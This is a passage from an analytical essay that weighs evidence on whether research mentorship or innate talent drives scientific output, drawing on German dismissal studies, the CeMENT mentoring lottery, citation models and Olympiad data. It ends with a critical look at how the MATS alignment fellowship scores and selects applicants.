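Sponsorship probably mattered most for becoming a full professor, because appointments depend partly on references. It probably mattered less for citations, although a well-connected author may also find more readers. The comparison with earlier students removes some of the sponsorship effect, because they could lose their sponsors too. Someone who finished at Göttingen in 1932 had a little more time to use her professors' help, but she also lost much of it if those who knew her work left Germany a few years later. The gap between her and a 1936 graduate therefore probably reflects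 training more than a simple gap between departments would, though we can't say how much more.

Checking whether professors suffered the same loss can also help show what the students lost. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) uses publications from 1925 to 1938 to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. If working near excellent people makes anyone a better researcher, those who lost excellent colleagues should have become less productive.

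Neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues that scientists lost had a significant effect on their work, even when those colleagues shared their speciality, such as two theoretical physicists in one department. The published version of *Peer effects in science* also found no evidence of local effects.

Losing a co-author did reduce scientists' productivity. A scientist of average quality who lost a co-author of average quality became 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a similar test. Productivity fell only among people who had written with the lost co-author in the previous four years. People who lost a very good co-author also produced less in papers that the co-author had not worked on, so they had lost more than the co-author's work on joint papers.

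In an abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* that compares the two studies, Waldinger concludes that the local department matters much more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere. If he is right, much of the harm to students was a loss of contacts. But students also have more to learn than professors do, which could also explain the contrast between the two groups. A professor who already knows how to choose a problem and write a proof would lose little when a good colleague left, even if students were losing one of their best teachers.

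A 2002 study of undergraduates by Dale and Krueger, which Waldinger cites, gives the network explanation some support. It compared students admitted to similar sets of colleges. Those who attended a more selective college did not generally earn more, but students from disadvantaged families did. This may be because they started with fewer useful contacts, although they may also have had more to gain from the teaching.

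A mentor's death would be a more direct test of what one person contributes, since it removes only that person from the department. Waldinger describes research by Azoulay, Wang and Zivin on deaths among co-authors in the life sciences. When a prolific scientist died, their co-authors became less productive, and the loss was no greater for those who had worked in the same place. This agrees with the German evidence that working together matters more than working nearby. But, unlike in Germany, recent co-authors lost no more than those who had worked with the scientist long before, so an interrupted project can't be the whole explanation. The co-authors were already researchers, so we can't infer from the study what a student loses when a supervisor dies.

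Over longer periods, the dismissals also changed who joined the departments. Waldinger (2012) estimated that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, and that the damage lasted until at least 1980. Losing 10% of its facilities to Allied bombing lowered output by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments recovered by 1961. Waldinger told Clarivate that after a department lost its stars, the quality of the people it hired collapsed. He suggested that the department could no longer recognise good people, or that good people no longer wanted to come. Strong researchers may therefore improve a department by attracting and choosing talented people as well as by teaching them, and even a natural experiment will mix the effects of selection and teaching if it runs for long enough.

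### A lottery for mentoring

Researchers can use a lottery to test a particular kind of teaching without waiting for a historical accident. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West studied college students who were randomly assigned to professors for required courses. Introductory professors significantly affected how well students did, both in the course itself and in later ones. Waldinger notes that in mathematics and science, students of more senior and experienced professors did worse in the introductory course but better in the courses that followed. A test at the end of a programme could therefore favour the wrong teachers, although learning calculus in lectures is very different from learning to do research.

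A closer comparison for mentorship is the American Economic Association's CeMENT workshops for female assistant professors, who hold junior posts and are later considered for tenure, a permanent position. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women who had applied to one of six workshops between 2004 and 2014.

Each workshop lasted two days. Participants worked in groups of four or five with similar research interests, joined by one or two senior economists. Each participant sent round a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group spent about an hour on each person's work. Senior women also held panels on publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and combining work with family life. The organisers hoped that participants would stay in touch afterwards, and many did for years.

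There were more suitable applicants than places, so the organisers sorted them by research area and drew lots within each area. Of the women in the study, 202 won a place and 163 did not. Those who attended and those who did not had similar backgrounds; about a third of each group, for instance, had doctorates from a top-ten institution.

Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 28 reapplied and later attended. Ginther and colleagues used the original draw as an instrument, much as Waldinger used the dismissals. Counting the 28 with the winners would have reintroduced selection bias, since persistent people may do better anyway. If every winner attended and 17% of the losers eventually did, winning the draw raised attendance by 83 percentage points. A workshop that raised attendees' chance of tenure by 10 points would then produce a gap of only 8.3 points between winners and losers, and dividing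 by 0.83 recovers the full effect. Many MATS applicants also reapply, so a lottery there would need the same correction.

The table shows the results as of autumn 2018, 4 to 14 years after the workshops. The 95% ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| Job in 2018 | Average for all the women | Effect of attending | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or on track for a tenure decision | 74% | +11 points | 0 to +22 |
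| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5 points | −17 to +6 |
| Tenured in a top-30 department | 9% | +7 points | 0 to +14 |
| Tenured in a top-50 department | 13% | +9 points | +1 to +17 |
| Tenured in an unranked department | 19% | −12 points | −22 to −2 |
| Outside academia | 23% | −10 points | −20 to +1 |

The workshops kept more women in academic careers but did not detectably raise the number with tenure. More participants had tenure-track jobs, so some were probably still waiting for a tenure decision. The workshops also seem to have moved some women who would have had tenure at an unranked department towards better-known ones.

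Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before tenure; the average for all the women was 7.3. They had about 0.2 more papers in the top five journals, where the average was 0.3. The study describes the increase of 0.15 grants as significant in its text but does not mark it as significant in its table, and the 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 0.33.

The early results had looked stronger. Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, found that after five years the women admitted in 2004 had about three more publications and 0.4 more grants than the women who lost the lottery. They compared one cohort over a fixed five years, so their figures don't measure quite the same thing as the later ones. But the early figures are still a reason not to rely on the first cohort of any programme, even one chosen by lottery.

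The later results have weaknesses too. The trial began before the association had a registry for experiments, so the researchers registered it only afterwards. They also tested several outcomes, including tenure at four cut-offs in the rankings. The effects were significant for the top 30 and top 50 but not for the top 100 or top 200. The workshops may have mainly helped women near the top, or the pattern may partly reflect luck in where the cut-offs fell. The tenure results were similar when the analysis was limited to the first five cohorts, so the recent, untenured cohort did not produce them.

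The participants may have become better researchers, or they may have learned how the profession works and met people who could help them. To distinguish between these explanations, Ginther and colleagues controlled for each woman's publications and grants before tenure. The effect on tenure in a top-30 department fell from 6.9 to 3.8 percentage points, and the effect for the top 50 fell from 9.3 to 6.2. They suggest that role models, networks and knowledge of how to navigate the system may account for some of the remaining effect.

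The split is rough, because a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, and contacts may also help someone publish. But two days is not long to improve a person's research ability, and each participant got only about an hour's discussion of her own work. Much of the benefit probably came from information about the profession and from relationships that lasted well beyond the workshop.

If so, some of the benefit may have come at the expense of other candidates for the same jobs, possibly including women who lost the draw. The same is true of the full professorships in Waldinger's study. Additional papers are better evidence that the field gained, though journal space is also limited.

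### From doctorates and workshops to a fellowship

MATS falls between these two kinds of training. Its main programme lasts 12 weeks, while a German dissertation took about three years. If the benefit of good professors built up evenly over that time, 12 weeks would provide about a thirteenth of it, raising the chance of publishing in a top journal by one percentage point instead of 13. That estimate is probably too low, since a mentor's advice on which problem to choose may matter most in the first few weeks. CeMENT also shows that a short programme can have lasting effects if participants keep in touch with the people they meet. At an hour a week, a MATS fellow gets about ten times as much individual discussion as a CeMENT participant did.

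The German study is most useful as evidence that teaching still matters after careful selection. Doctoral students were already a small minority of mathematics students, and the best of them competed to work with the leading professors. Waldinger argues that the quality of training mattered even in a field this selective. MATS is also very selective, but its selectivity alone is no reason to think that its fellows have little left to learn.

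However, every student in his study earned a doctorate, so he measured the effect of having better professors rather than of having any. The German figures may therefore understate how much mentorship helps a fellow who would otherwise have worked alone.

The gain should also depend on a fellow's experience and contacts. An undergraduate with no contacts in alignment resembles Waldinger's students, who lost a lot when their departments declined. A senior engineer who already works with alignment researchers is more like the professors Waldinger studied, who suffered when they lost co-authors but not when other good colleagues left. Such an engineer may gain more from writing a paper with the mentor than from working in the same office.

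CeMENT's participants already had doctorates and academic jobs, so the trial is weak evidence about teaching someone to do research for the first time. It is better evidence about sponsorship, and it suggests that the connections fellows make could matter even if they learn little in three months.

Like CeMENT, a fellowship could draw lots among applicants it would be happy to admit, which would give it the comparison group that MATS lacks. Even with 365 women and up to 14 years of follow-up, the estimated effect of CeMENT on tenure in a top-50 department ranges from 1 to 17 percentage points. The summer 2026 MATS cohort had about 120 places, so a lottery for some of them would have to run over several cohorts to detect an effect of similar size.

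## If a few researchers produce most of the value, does that show their ability cannot be taught?

Waldinger's study of the dismissals and the CeMENT lottery measured what training does for researchers on average. Someone could accept both results and still believe that the few best researchers would have been excellent anyway. The argument for this talent-driven view runs as follows:

- Research output is heavy-tailed, which means that a small share of researchers produces a large share of the total.
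- The gaps come largely from differences between people, not from luck.
- Those differences are stable over a career.
- So who the researchers are matters more than how they trained.

Studies of academic science provide good evidence that output is unequal and fair evidence that scientists differ in lasting ways. But this doesn't show that their ability cannot be taught, because lasting differences can come from training, early luck or a good job as well as from talent.

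### How unequal is research output?

About 10% of scientists produce 50% of publications, according to *Success in Science* (2026), which cites earlier work on Poland and 11 European countries. But most papers have several authors, so a scientist's paper count partly measures how productive their collaborators are.

In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate each person's contribution from that of their co-authors. They studied 198,202 researchers in six fields, all at least 15 years into their careers. They assumed that the number of papers two people write together each year depends on the sum of their personal rates, and estimated the rates that best fitted the whole network of co-authors. The rates were fairly similar, following a bell curve with a mean of 0.39 papers a year and a standard deviation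 of 0.15. A researcher's total number of papers correlated at 0.70 with her number of highly productive co-authors, but at only 0.21 with her own rate.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each person added to the chance that a paper would be among the most cited 8% in its field. Even after the adjustment for co-authors, most people added little and a small minority added a lot. Much of the inequality in paper counts may therefore reflect whom people work with, but the inequality in impact is harder to explain this way.

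These figures describe academic science, and the spread among alignment researchers could be wider or narrower. Citations would also be an awkward measure of it, since some useful alignment work is software, and some is safety testing that companies keep internal.

### A constant factor for each scientist

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate the effect of the individual scientist from luck. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn wrote his prizewinning work after Yale forced him to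 retire.

This randomness might suggest that impact is all luck. To test that, Sinatra and colleagues built a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same lottery, and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduced the random timing. But in the real data the most cited papers tended to come from scientists whose other papers were also highly cited, and the model could not reproduce that. They therefore gave each scientist a constant factor, Q:

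citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which is random and has the same distribution for every scientist. If p is 10, a scientist with a Q of 1.5 gets 15 citations and one with a Q of 10 gets 100.

For someone with many papers, Q is proportional to the geometric mean of their papers' citation counts, which gives little weight to a single hit. Three papers with 5, 10 and 20 citations have a geometric mean of 10, and so do three papers with 1, 1 and 1,000. Q therefore measures a consistently good record. It could rate a researcher who made a breakthrough no higher than a steady colleague, which makes it a risky measure for anyone who expects most of the value in alignment to come from one or two breakthroughs.

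The model's estimates also suggest that luck affects the impact of a single paper more than Q does. On a logarithmic scale, the variance is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so differences in Q account for only about 18% of the variation in the impact of single papers (0.21 / 1.14). Over 20 papers, much of the luck averages out, and Q accounts for about 82% of the variation in scientists' average impact. A physicist in the top 1% for Q gets about three times as many citations as the median physicist would for the same project, while a project in the top 1% for luck gets about nine times as many as the median project.

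The talent-driven view is right that scientists differ, but much of the heavy tail in the impact of single papers is luck. Talent and luck also work together. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, while a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect 250 for the best of 100. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the same model fits careers in other creative fields.

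It is more doubtful that Q measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the model may not need a talent factor. In its simple account of citation, authors cite a few random papers and copy some of those papers' references, so papers with many citations attract more. This account doesn't fit the physicists' careers, but the paper argues that an upgraded version could. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which applies the Q model to software developers, also warns against treating Q as ability. It cites an argument that Q reflects promotion more than quality, and suggests Q is better interpreted as an advantage of position.

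### What stability can show

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether Q changes by comparing the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists, each with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the change was no larger than chance would produce. The test could easily miss moderate growth in one person, because with 25 papers in each half, Q would have to rise by about 70% to stand out clearly from luck. But Sinatra and colleagues also found no systematic change across all 823 careers, where a general rise should have been visible.

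The more serious limit is that the measurement starts late. A physicist with 25 papers has usually finished her doctorate, so comparing her first 25 papers with her next 25 can't show what her adviser did for her. Learned traits can also be as stable as inborn ones. Most people learn their native language as children and keep it for life.

Sinatra and colleagues do not claim that Q is inborn. They say that its dependence on education and institution "remains unknown", and that learning where it comes from might improve the training of scientists. Their sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, so it can't show whether Q was changing among people still learning to do research.

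Larger datasets leave the same question open. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,000 late-career scientists and found that most stayed at the level of productivity they had reached early on. The paper presents this as support for both the "sacred spark" theory, in which some scientists simply have a lasting drive to do research, and the theory of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings the means for more.

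*Top performers and top journals* (2026) provides little evidence against lasting differences in talent. Among 144,314 authors, permanent differences between people explained less than 1% of the variation in who became a top performer that remained after controlling for how much people published and in which journals. Any lasting talent would show up mainly in those two things, so controlling for them would hide most of its effect.

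### How a small early lead grows

Cumulative advantage can produce large, stable differences between people of equal ability. Suppose two equally able researchers compete for one grant every year. Each starts with one past success, and her chance of winning is her share of the pair's successes so far.

The first grant is a coin toss. The winner then has two of the three successes, so her chance of winning the second grant is 67%. If she wins that too, her chance of winning the third is 75%. After 19 grants, there is a 50% chance that one of the two researchers has won at least 15. If every grant were a coin toss, that chance would be about 2%.

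As the grants add up, each new one changes the odds less, so the leader's success rate settles and by mid-career looks like a personal trait. The results would look exactly the same if the researchers in each pair had a fixed difference in ability, with one researcher's chance of winning each grant set at random, uniformly between 0 and 100%. The chance that she wins both of the first two grants, for example, is one in three either way. We couldn't tell from any amount of data on who won whether the winners were better or had just won early.

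To find out, researchers need cases where the early lead was nearly accidental. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* describes a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant. The winners later received more than twice as much funding as those who missed.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) found a similar effect on attention to papers in a randomised experiment. AI agents chose papers from a list after the experimenters had randomly given some papers a head start in popularity. The agents picked papers with a head start at 60% of later opportunities, compared with 14% for the same papers without one. People may react less strongly than AI agents do.

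If success brings more success, inequality among researchers should grow with time since the doctorate. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that it does, more clearly for numbers of papers than for numbers of co-authors. This is weaker evidence than the grant study because it compares different people at different career stages, and because inequality would also grow if able people learned faster.

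A mentor can provide the early lead. Li and colleagues found that researchers who wrote with a high-impact senior co-author in their first five years had a 40% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field ten years later, compared with 16% for other researchers. Some of this gap may exist because stronger researchers were more likely to get such co-authors, but any part that comes from the senior co-author's support will later look like a stable difference between people.

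Because of cumulative advantage, a tenfold gap in output after 20 years could have grown from a much smaller gap at the start. Talent still matters, since an abler student is more likely to win the first grant.

### Where people trained and where they work

A good job can also make someone's output consistently high. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of training and workplace among 2,453 academics at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates at other prestigious departments. They then built two sets of matched pairs of academics who were similar in age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training.

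In one set of pairs, both people worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained somewhere more prestigious. In the other set, both had similar training and similar records before they were hired, but one was hired somewhere more prestigious. The table shows how the person with the more prestigious training or job did in the first five years.

| What differed within the pair | Extra papers | Extra citations |
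|---|---|---|
| Prestige of doctoral training | no significant difference | 301 |
| Prestige of workplace | 5.1 | 344 |

Way and colleagues conclude that people's productivity is driven by where they work rather than where they trained. They also looked for signs that prestigious departments hire people who are already more productive, push everyone to meet higher expectations, or keep only the most productive. None of these could explain the size of the effect, so the remaining explanation was the help that a department gives its staff. A later study, described in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), suggests what this help might be. It compared 778 academics who had moved between universities, and traced the productivity of prestigious departments to their larger number of funded junior researchers.

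A scientist's output can reflect her workplace as well as her talent. If she spends 20 years in a department full of funded students, her output will be steadily high, and a database of papers can't show how much of it she would have produced elsewhere.

But the study is weaker evidence that training doesn't matter. Someone who trained at a modest department and still got a job at a top one is probably unusually able, so comparing her with a colleague from a famous doctoral programme will hide some of what the programme taught the colleague. Better training may also help mainly by getting people a good job, and Way and colleagues studied only people who already had one. Waldinger's study included many students who never became professors, which may be why he found a large effect of training.

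Small differences in training can matter a lot at that stage. Earlier research found that top-ranked universities have produced about two to six times as many academics as lower-ranked ones. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* re-examines that research and shows in simulations that, when the hiring bar is high, small differences in students' average productivity are enough to cause gaps this large.

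The workplace result has weaknesses. The person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57% of the pairs, so a lot of variation between individuals remains. Hiring committees also see things the study couldn't match on, such as letters of recommendation. Way and colleagues reply that anything that predicts future productivity should also have shown up in people's earlier records, but a letter may describe promise that hasn't yet led to papers.

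Other studies disagree about how much the institution matters. *The European research elite* (2025), a study of academics in 11 countries, found that institutional factors were weak predictors of high productivity, and took this as support for the "sacred spark" theory. But its institutional measures covered administrative and financial conditions, which differ from having excellent colleagues or many students.

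By contrast, *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that impact was closely tied to where people worked. Foreign-trained academics in the United States wrote more of the papers in the top 1% by citations, but 96% of that lead disappeared in comparisons of people at the same institution and in the same field, rank and year. Their lead in total papers fell by only 22%. Good institutions may help people write highly cited papers, or may hire people who already do.

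### Ability before graduate school

All these studies measure people after their training has begun. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) starts earlier, with 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, and this group averaged 16 out of 42. The paper then traces which of them earned a doctorate in mathematics and counts their publications and citations up to 2015.

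Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, as graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes. That figure is based on few people, since only 0.2% of all contestants won a Fields Medal.

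This is good evidence for selection. No doctoral adviser had taught these teenagers yet, but their scores still predicted research they did decades later. The scores were predictive even within a tiny elite, where the narrow range of ability should weaken any correlation.

But Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from poorer countries achieved less in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in publications is about as large as a 13-point difference in exam scores would predict. Contestants from middle-income countries were in between.

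Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly what causes the gap. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and a talented student there may need a better-paid career than mathematics. Contestants from poorer countries might also have trained harder for the exam, in which case the same score would reflect less ability, although rich countries probably have better training camps. Much of the gap could come from people who never entered the field, rather than from people who entered it and learned less. Under each of these explanations except exam training, ability at 18 was not enough by itself.

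Agarwal and Gaule use the word "talent" for problem-solving ability that may come from nature, practice or both, so the scores aren't a measure of inborn talent either. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (2026), they later tested how much teaching can change this ability. They randomly assigned 620 top mathematics students from 44 countries to either an 18-week online course in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) or independent study with equivalent materials.

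Students offered the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam. About half of them barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged. Agarwal and Gaule, using the random assignment as an instrument, estimate that full engagement raised scores by about 0.66 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain, because the students who kept going may have had the most to gain. Among 39 students who later reached the Olympiad, those assigned to the course did better on combinatorics problems but not on other topics, as we would expect if they had learned combinatorics and not just become more confident.

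The trial shows that people near the top of the ability range can still learn a lot from teaching, and students who started out stronger gained more. But it measured exam results after 18 weeks of combinatorics, so it doesn't show whether someone can learn to choose good research problems.

### Three explanations for the same tail

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers each produce one unit of valuable work and the other 100 each produce nine. The top 10% then produce half of the total, as in *Success in Science*. The table shows three possible explanations and, for each, what would happen if all 1,000 received excellent training.

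| Why 100 people produce nine units | Total now | Total if everyone had excellent training |
|---|---|---|
| They were born with rare talent, and training has no effect | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| They received rare training, which would have helped anyone equally | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| They have both talent and training, and neither helps without the other | 1,800 | 2,600 |

In the last row, 200 people have the talent and half of all researchers get the training, so 100 people have both. Extra output requires both. Training everyone would let the other 100 talented people produce nine units each.

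In each case the distribution of output is the same today, and each person's output could stay constant throughout her career. Q would be equally stable, and ranking people by Q would pick out the same 100. A funder therefore can't use the heavy tail to decide whether to pay for finding people or for training them.

The Olympiad studies fit the last row best, though in a milder form. Early ability predicted later research, equally able people did worse in poorer countries, and the strongest students gained most from a course. If talent and training multiply, the value of training someone depends on how well we can spot talent beforehand. In the example, training an untrained researcher picked at random would add 1.6 units on average, compared with 8 for one with the talent.

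## How well can strong alignment researchers be spotted in advance?

Psychologists measure how well a test spots talented people in advance by its predictive validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. It ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

Even a good test misses many of the applicants who would perform best. Suppose a programme admits the 6% of applicants with the highest scores, and that scores and later performance both follow bell curves. With a predictive validity of 0.5, the programme would admit about 40% of the applicants who would later perform in the top 1%. With a validity of 0.3, it would admit about 21% of them, and a random draw would admit 6%.

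### Why a good test can look useless

Programmes rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they usually check a selection test only against the performance of those they admitted. An invented example with eight applicants shows how this can mislead.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Later performance (8 is best) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

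Across all eight, the correlation between score and performance is 0.76, and the four highest scorers all do better than the four lowest. If the programme admits only the top four and then checks the test on them, it will find a correlation of exactly zero and might drop a test that had picked the right people. This is range restriction, the same problem that made the Mensa members' IQ scores hard to interpret. The effect is usually less extreme. In a large pool, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.22 among the top 6% of scorers.

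Selecting on several criteria also distorts how much each one appears to matter. Suppose coding and research skill matter equally, and a programme admits anyone whose two marks out of ten add up to at least 15. A fellow with 10 for coding and 5 for research will do as well as one with 5 and 10. Among fellows who only just got in, a better coding mark always comes with a worse research mark, so coding appears not to matter.

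### How MATS scored its applicants

The most detailed evidence on selecting alignment researchers is the analysis of MATS admissions dated 10 May 2026, which covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. It is unsigned, not peer-reviewed, and hosted on a different website from MATS's official pages. Its notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did some of the work.

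The written conclusions also contradict the tables in several places, so the tables are a safer guide. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that a growing share of applicants have only a bachelor's degree, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. MATS wrote on a recruitment page for autumn 2026 that its standardised tests cover "the skills most predictive of success" for certain tracks, but gave no figures.

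Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the first that MATS screened centrally from start to finish. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991, and scoring reduced the pool to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems. For them, a language model graded each application and combined the grades into a composite score from 0 to 4:

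composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplies the research grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience is to the projects they want to join. An applicant with a 4 for research skills and a 3 for everything else gets a composite of 3.5 if their experience is directly relevant, but 2.7 if it is in a distant field. People already doing similar work therefore score higher than equally skilled newcomers.

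### Did mentors agree with the score?

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses the AUC to measure how well the score predicts which applicants mentors rank. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The composite score's AUC was 0.82 among all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. An AUC of 0.68 means that if we randomly pick one ranked and one unranked applicant from the last stage, the ranked applicant will have the lower score about a third of the time.

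The higher figure overstates how well the composite predicts mentors' choices, because mentors could rank only people who reached the last stage, and the composite largely decided who did. Even random numbers would seem to predict mentors' choices if MATS used them to decide which applications mentors saw. The lower figure understates it, because most of the low scorers were gone by the last stage. If mentors had read every application, the AUC would probably have been somewhere in between.

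| Composite score | Reached last stage | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | 100% | 29% |

The score works best for ruling people out. Some low scorers still reached the last stage, partly because MATS added 118 of them. Mentors ranked 11% of these, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. If MATS tracks the low scorers it admitted, it will have some evidence about people its score would have excluded.

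Agreement with mentors doesn't show that the scores predict good research, though, because the language model's scores and the mentors' judgments may reflect the same résumé features, whether or not those features lead to good research. The composite also had almost no correlation (0.05) with performance on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. Only 87 people took that test, and they had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among all applicants could be much higher.

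Mentors also differ in what they look for. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how each mentor or team of mentors ranked applicants. The correlation was +0.88 for Roger Grosse and −0.60 for Arthur Conmy, the mentor who prefers fellows who can already execute fast. But each ranked only eight people, so chance alone can easily produce a correlation of −0.60.

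### What predicted performance?

To estimate how well applications predict performance, we need to know how fellows did after they arrived. MATS has mentors' ratings of fellows in earlier cohorts, which it could compare with their applications. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* CodeSignal is a commercial coding test that applicants took.

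| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

MATS used coding test scores in selection, so applicants with better scores were more likely to get in. But among those admitted, mentors did not rate the higher scorers more highly. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

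The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks, because both distortions from the invented examples could affect it. Applicants with poor coding scores who still got in probably had other strengths. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, fellows with higher coding scores had lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. We would expect this pattern if MATS had accepted some strong coders despite weaker motivation. The data show that a higher coding score is little help in picking the best among people good enough to get in, but not that MATS could admit people who code badly and get equally good fellows.

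MATS kept testing applicants' coding. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), an autumn fellow describes a new test that involved writing evaluations of a language model's output. The fellow scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, and eight of nine streams (mentors or teams with a shared research agenda) rejected the application. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, accepted it, and the fellow thinks a detailed research proposal was the main reason for getting an interview. For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours and a 20-minute reasoning test.

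The last column of the table covers everything MATS could measure in an application. The written summary gives the explained share as below 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. All three are probably too high, because MATS appears to have tested each model on the same 55 to 67 fellows it was fitted to. A model with enough variables will seem to explain some of the variation even if every variable is random.

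We can roughly correct for this with a standard adjustment for the number of variables. The cohort 7.0 model seems to have used five: the coding score, education and three counts of relevant experience. The later models added four reviewers' grades. After the adjustment, the shares of variance explained fall to about 0%, 24% and 12%. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.35 among admitted fellows. Correlations among all applicants could be higher, because admitted fellows differ less from one another than applicants do.

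Human judgement may account for much of what made those later applications informative. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the reviewers' grades for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation with a language model's counts of skills on the résumé. The reviewers' grades explained 16% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8.0 and 18% in 9.0, while the counts explained 5% and 6%. The comparison left out most of the cohort 10.0 scoring system, so it isn't a fair test of automated screening.

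References gave MATS little information that its reviewers didn't already have. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. The 32 with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Adding these references to a model that already included the reviewers' grades did not improve its predictions. This weakens the case for the extra weight that such references seem to carry in admission.

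Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings, but MATS's results for them are even less certain. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that application data predicted who would publish with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but these models were also tested on the people used to fit them. The highest AUC came from just 21 fellows and has a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.97. With so few people, a model with several variables can reach 0.78 by fitting noise. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest single predictor was the reviewers' grade for past publications. This grade is useful for finding people who will publish, but it favours those who already had an adviser and a lab.

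### How good are mentors' ratings?

A selection test can look bad because the outcome it should predict is badly measured. MATS mentors rate fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS averages the four ratings, so half of the score doesn't measure research skill in the narrow sense.

Mentors' four ratings of a fellow seem to reflect one overall judgment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying score accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the ratings. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression in one area raises the ratings in the others. But some fellows may be better in all four areas, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

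Mentors also have different standards, and many supervise only one or two fellows. An 8 from a generous mentor may mean less than a 7 from a strict one, and nobody could predict from an application which kind of mentor a fellow will get. Mentors may also be reluctant to give low ratings to fellows they picked themselves.

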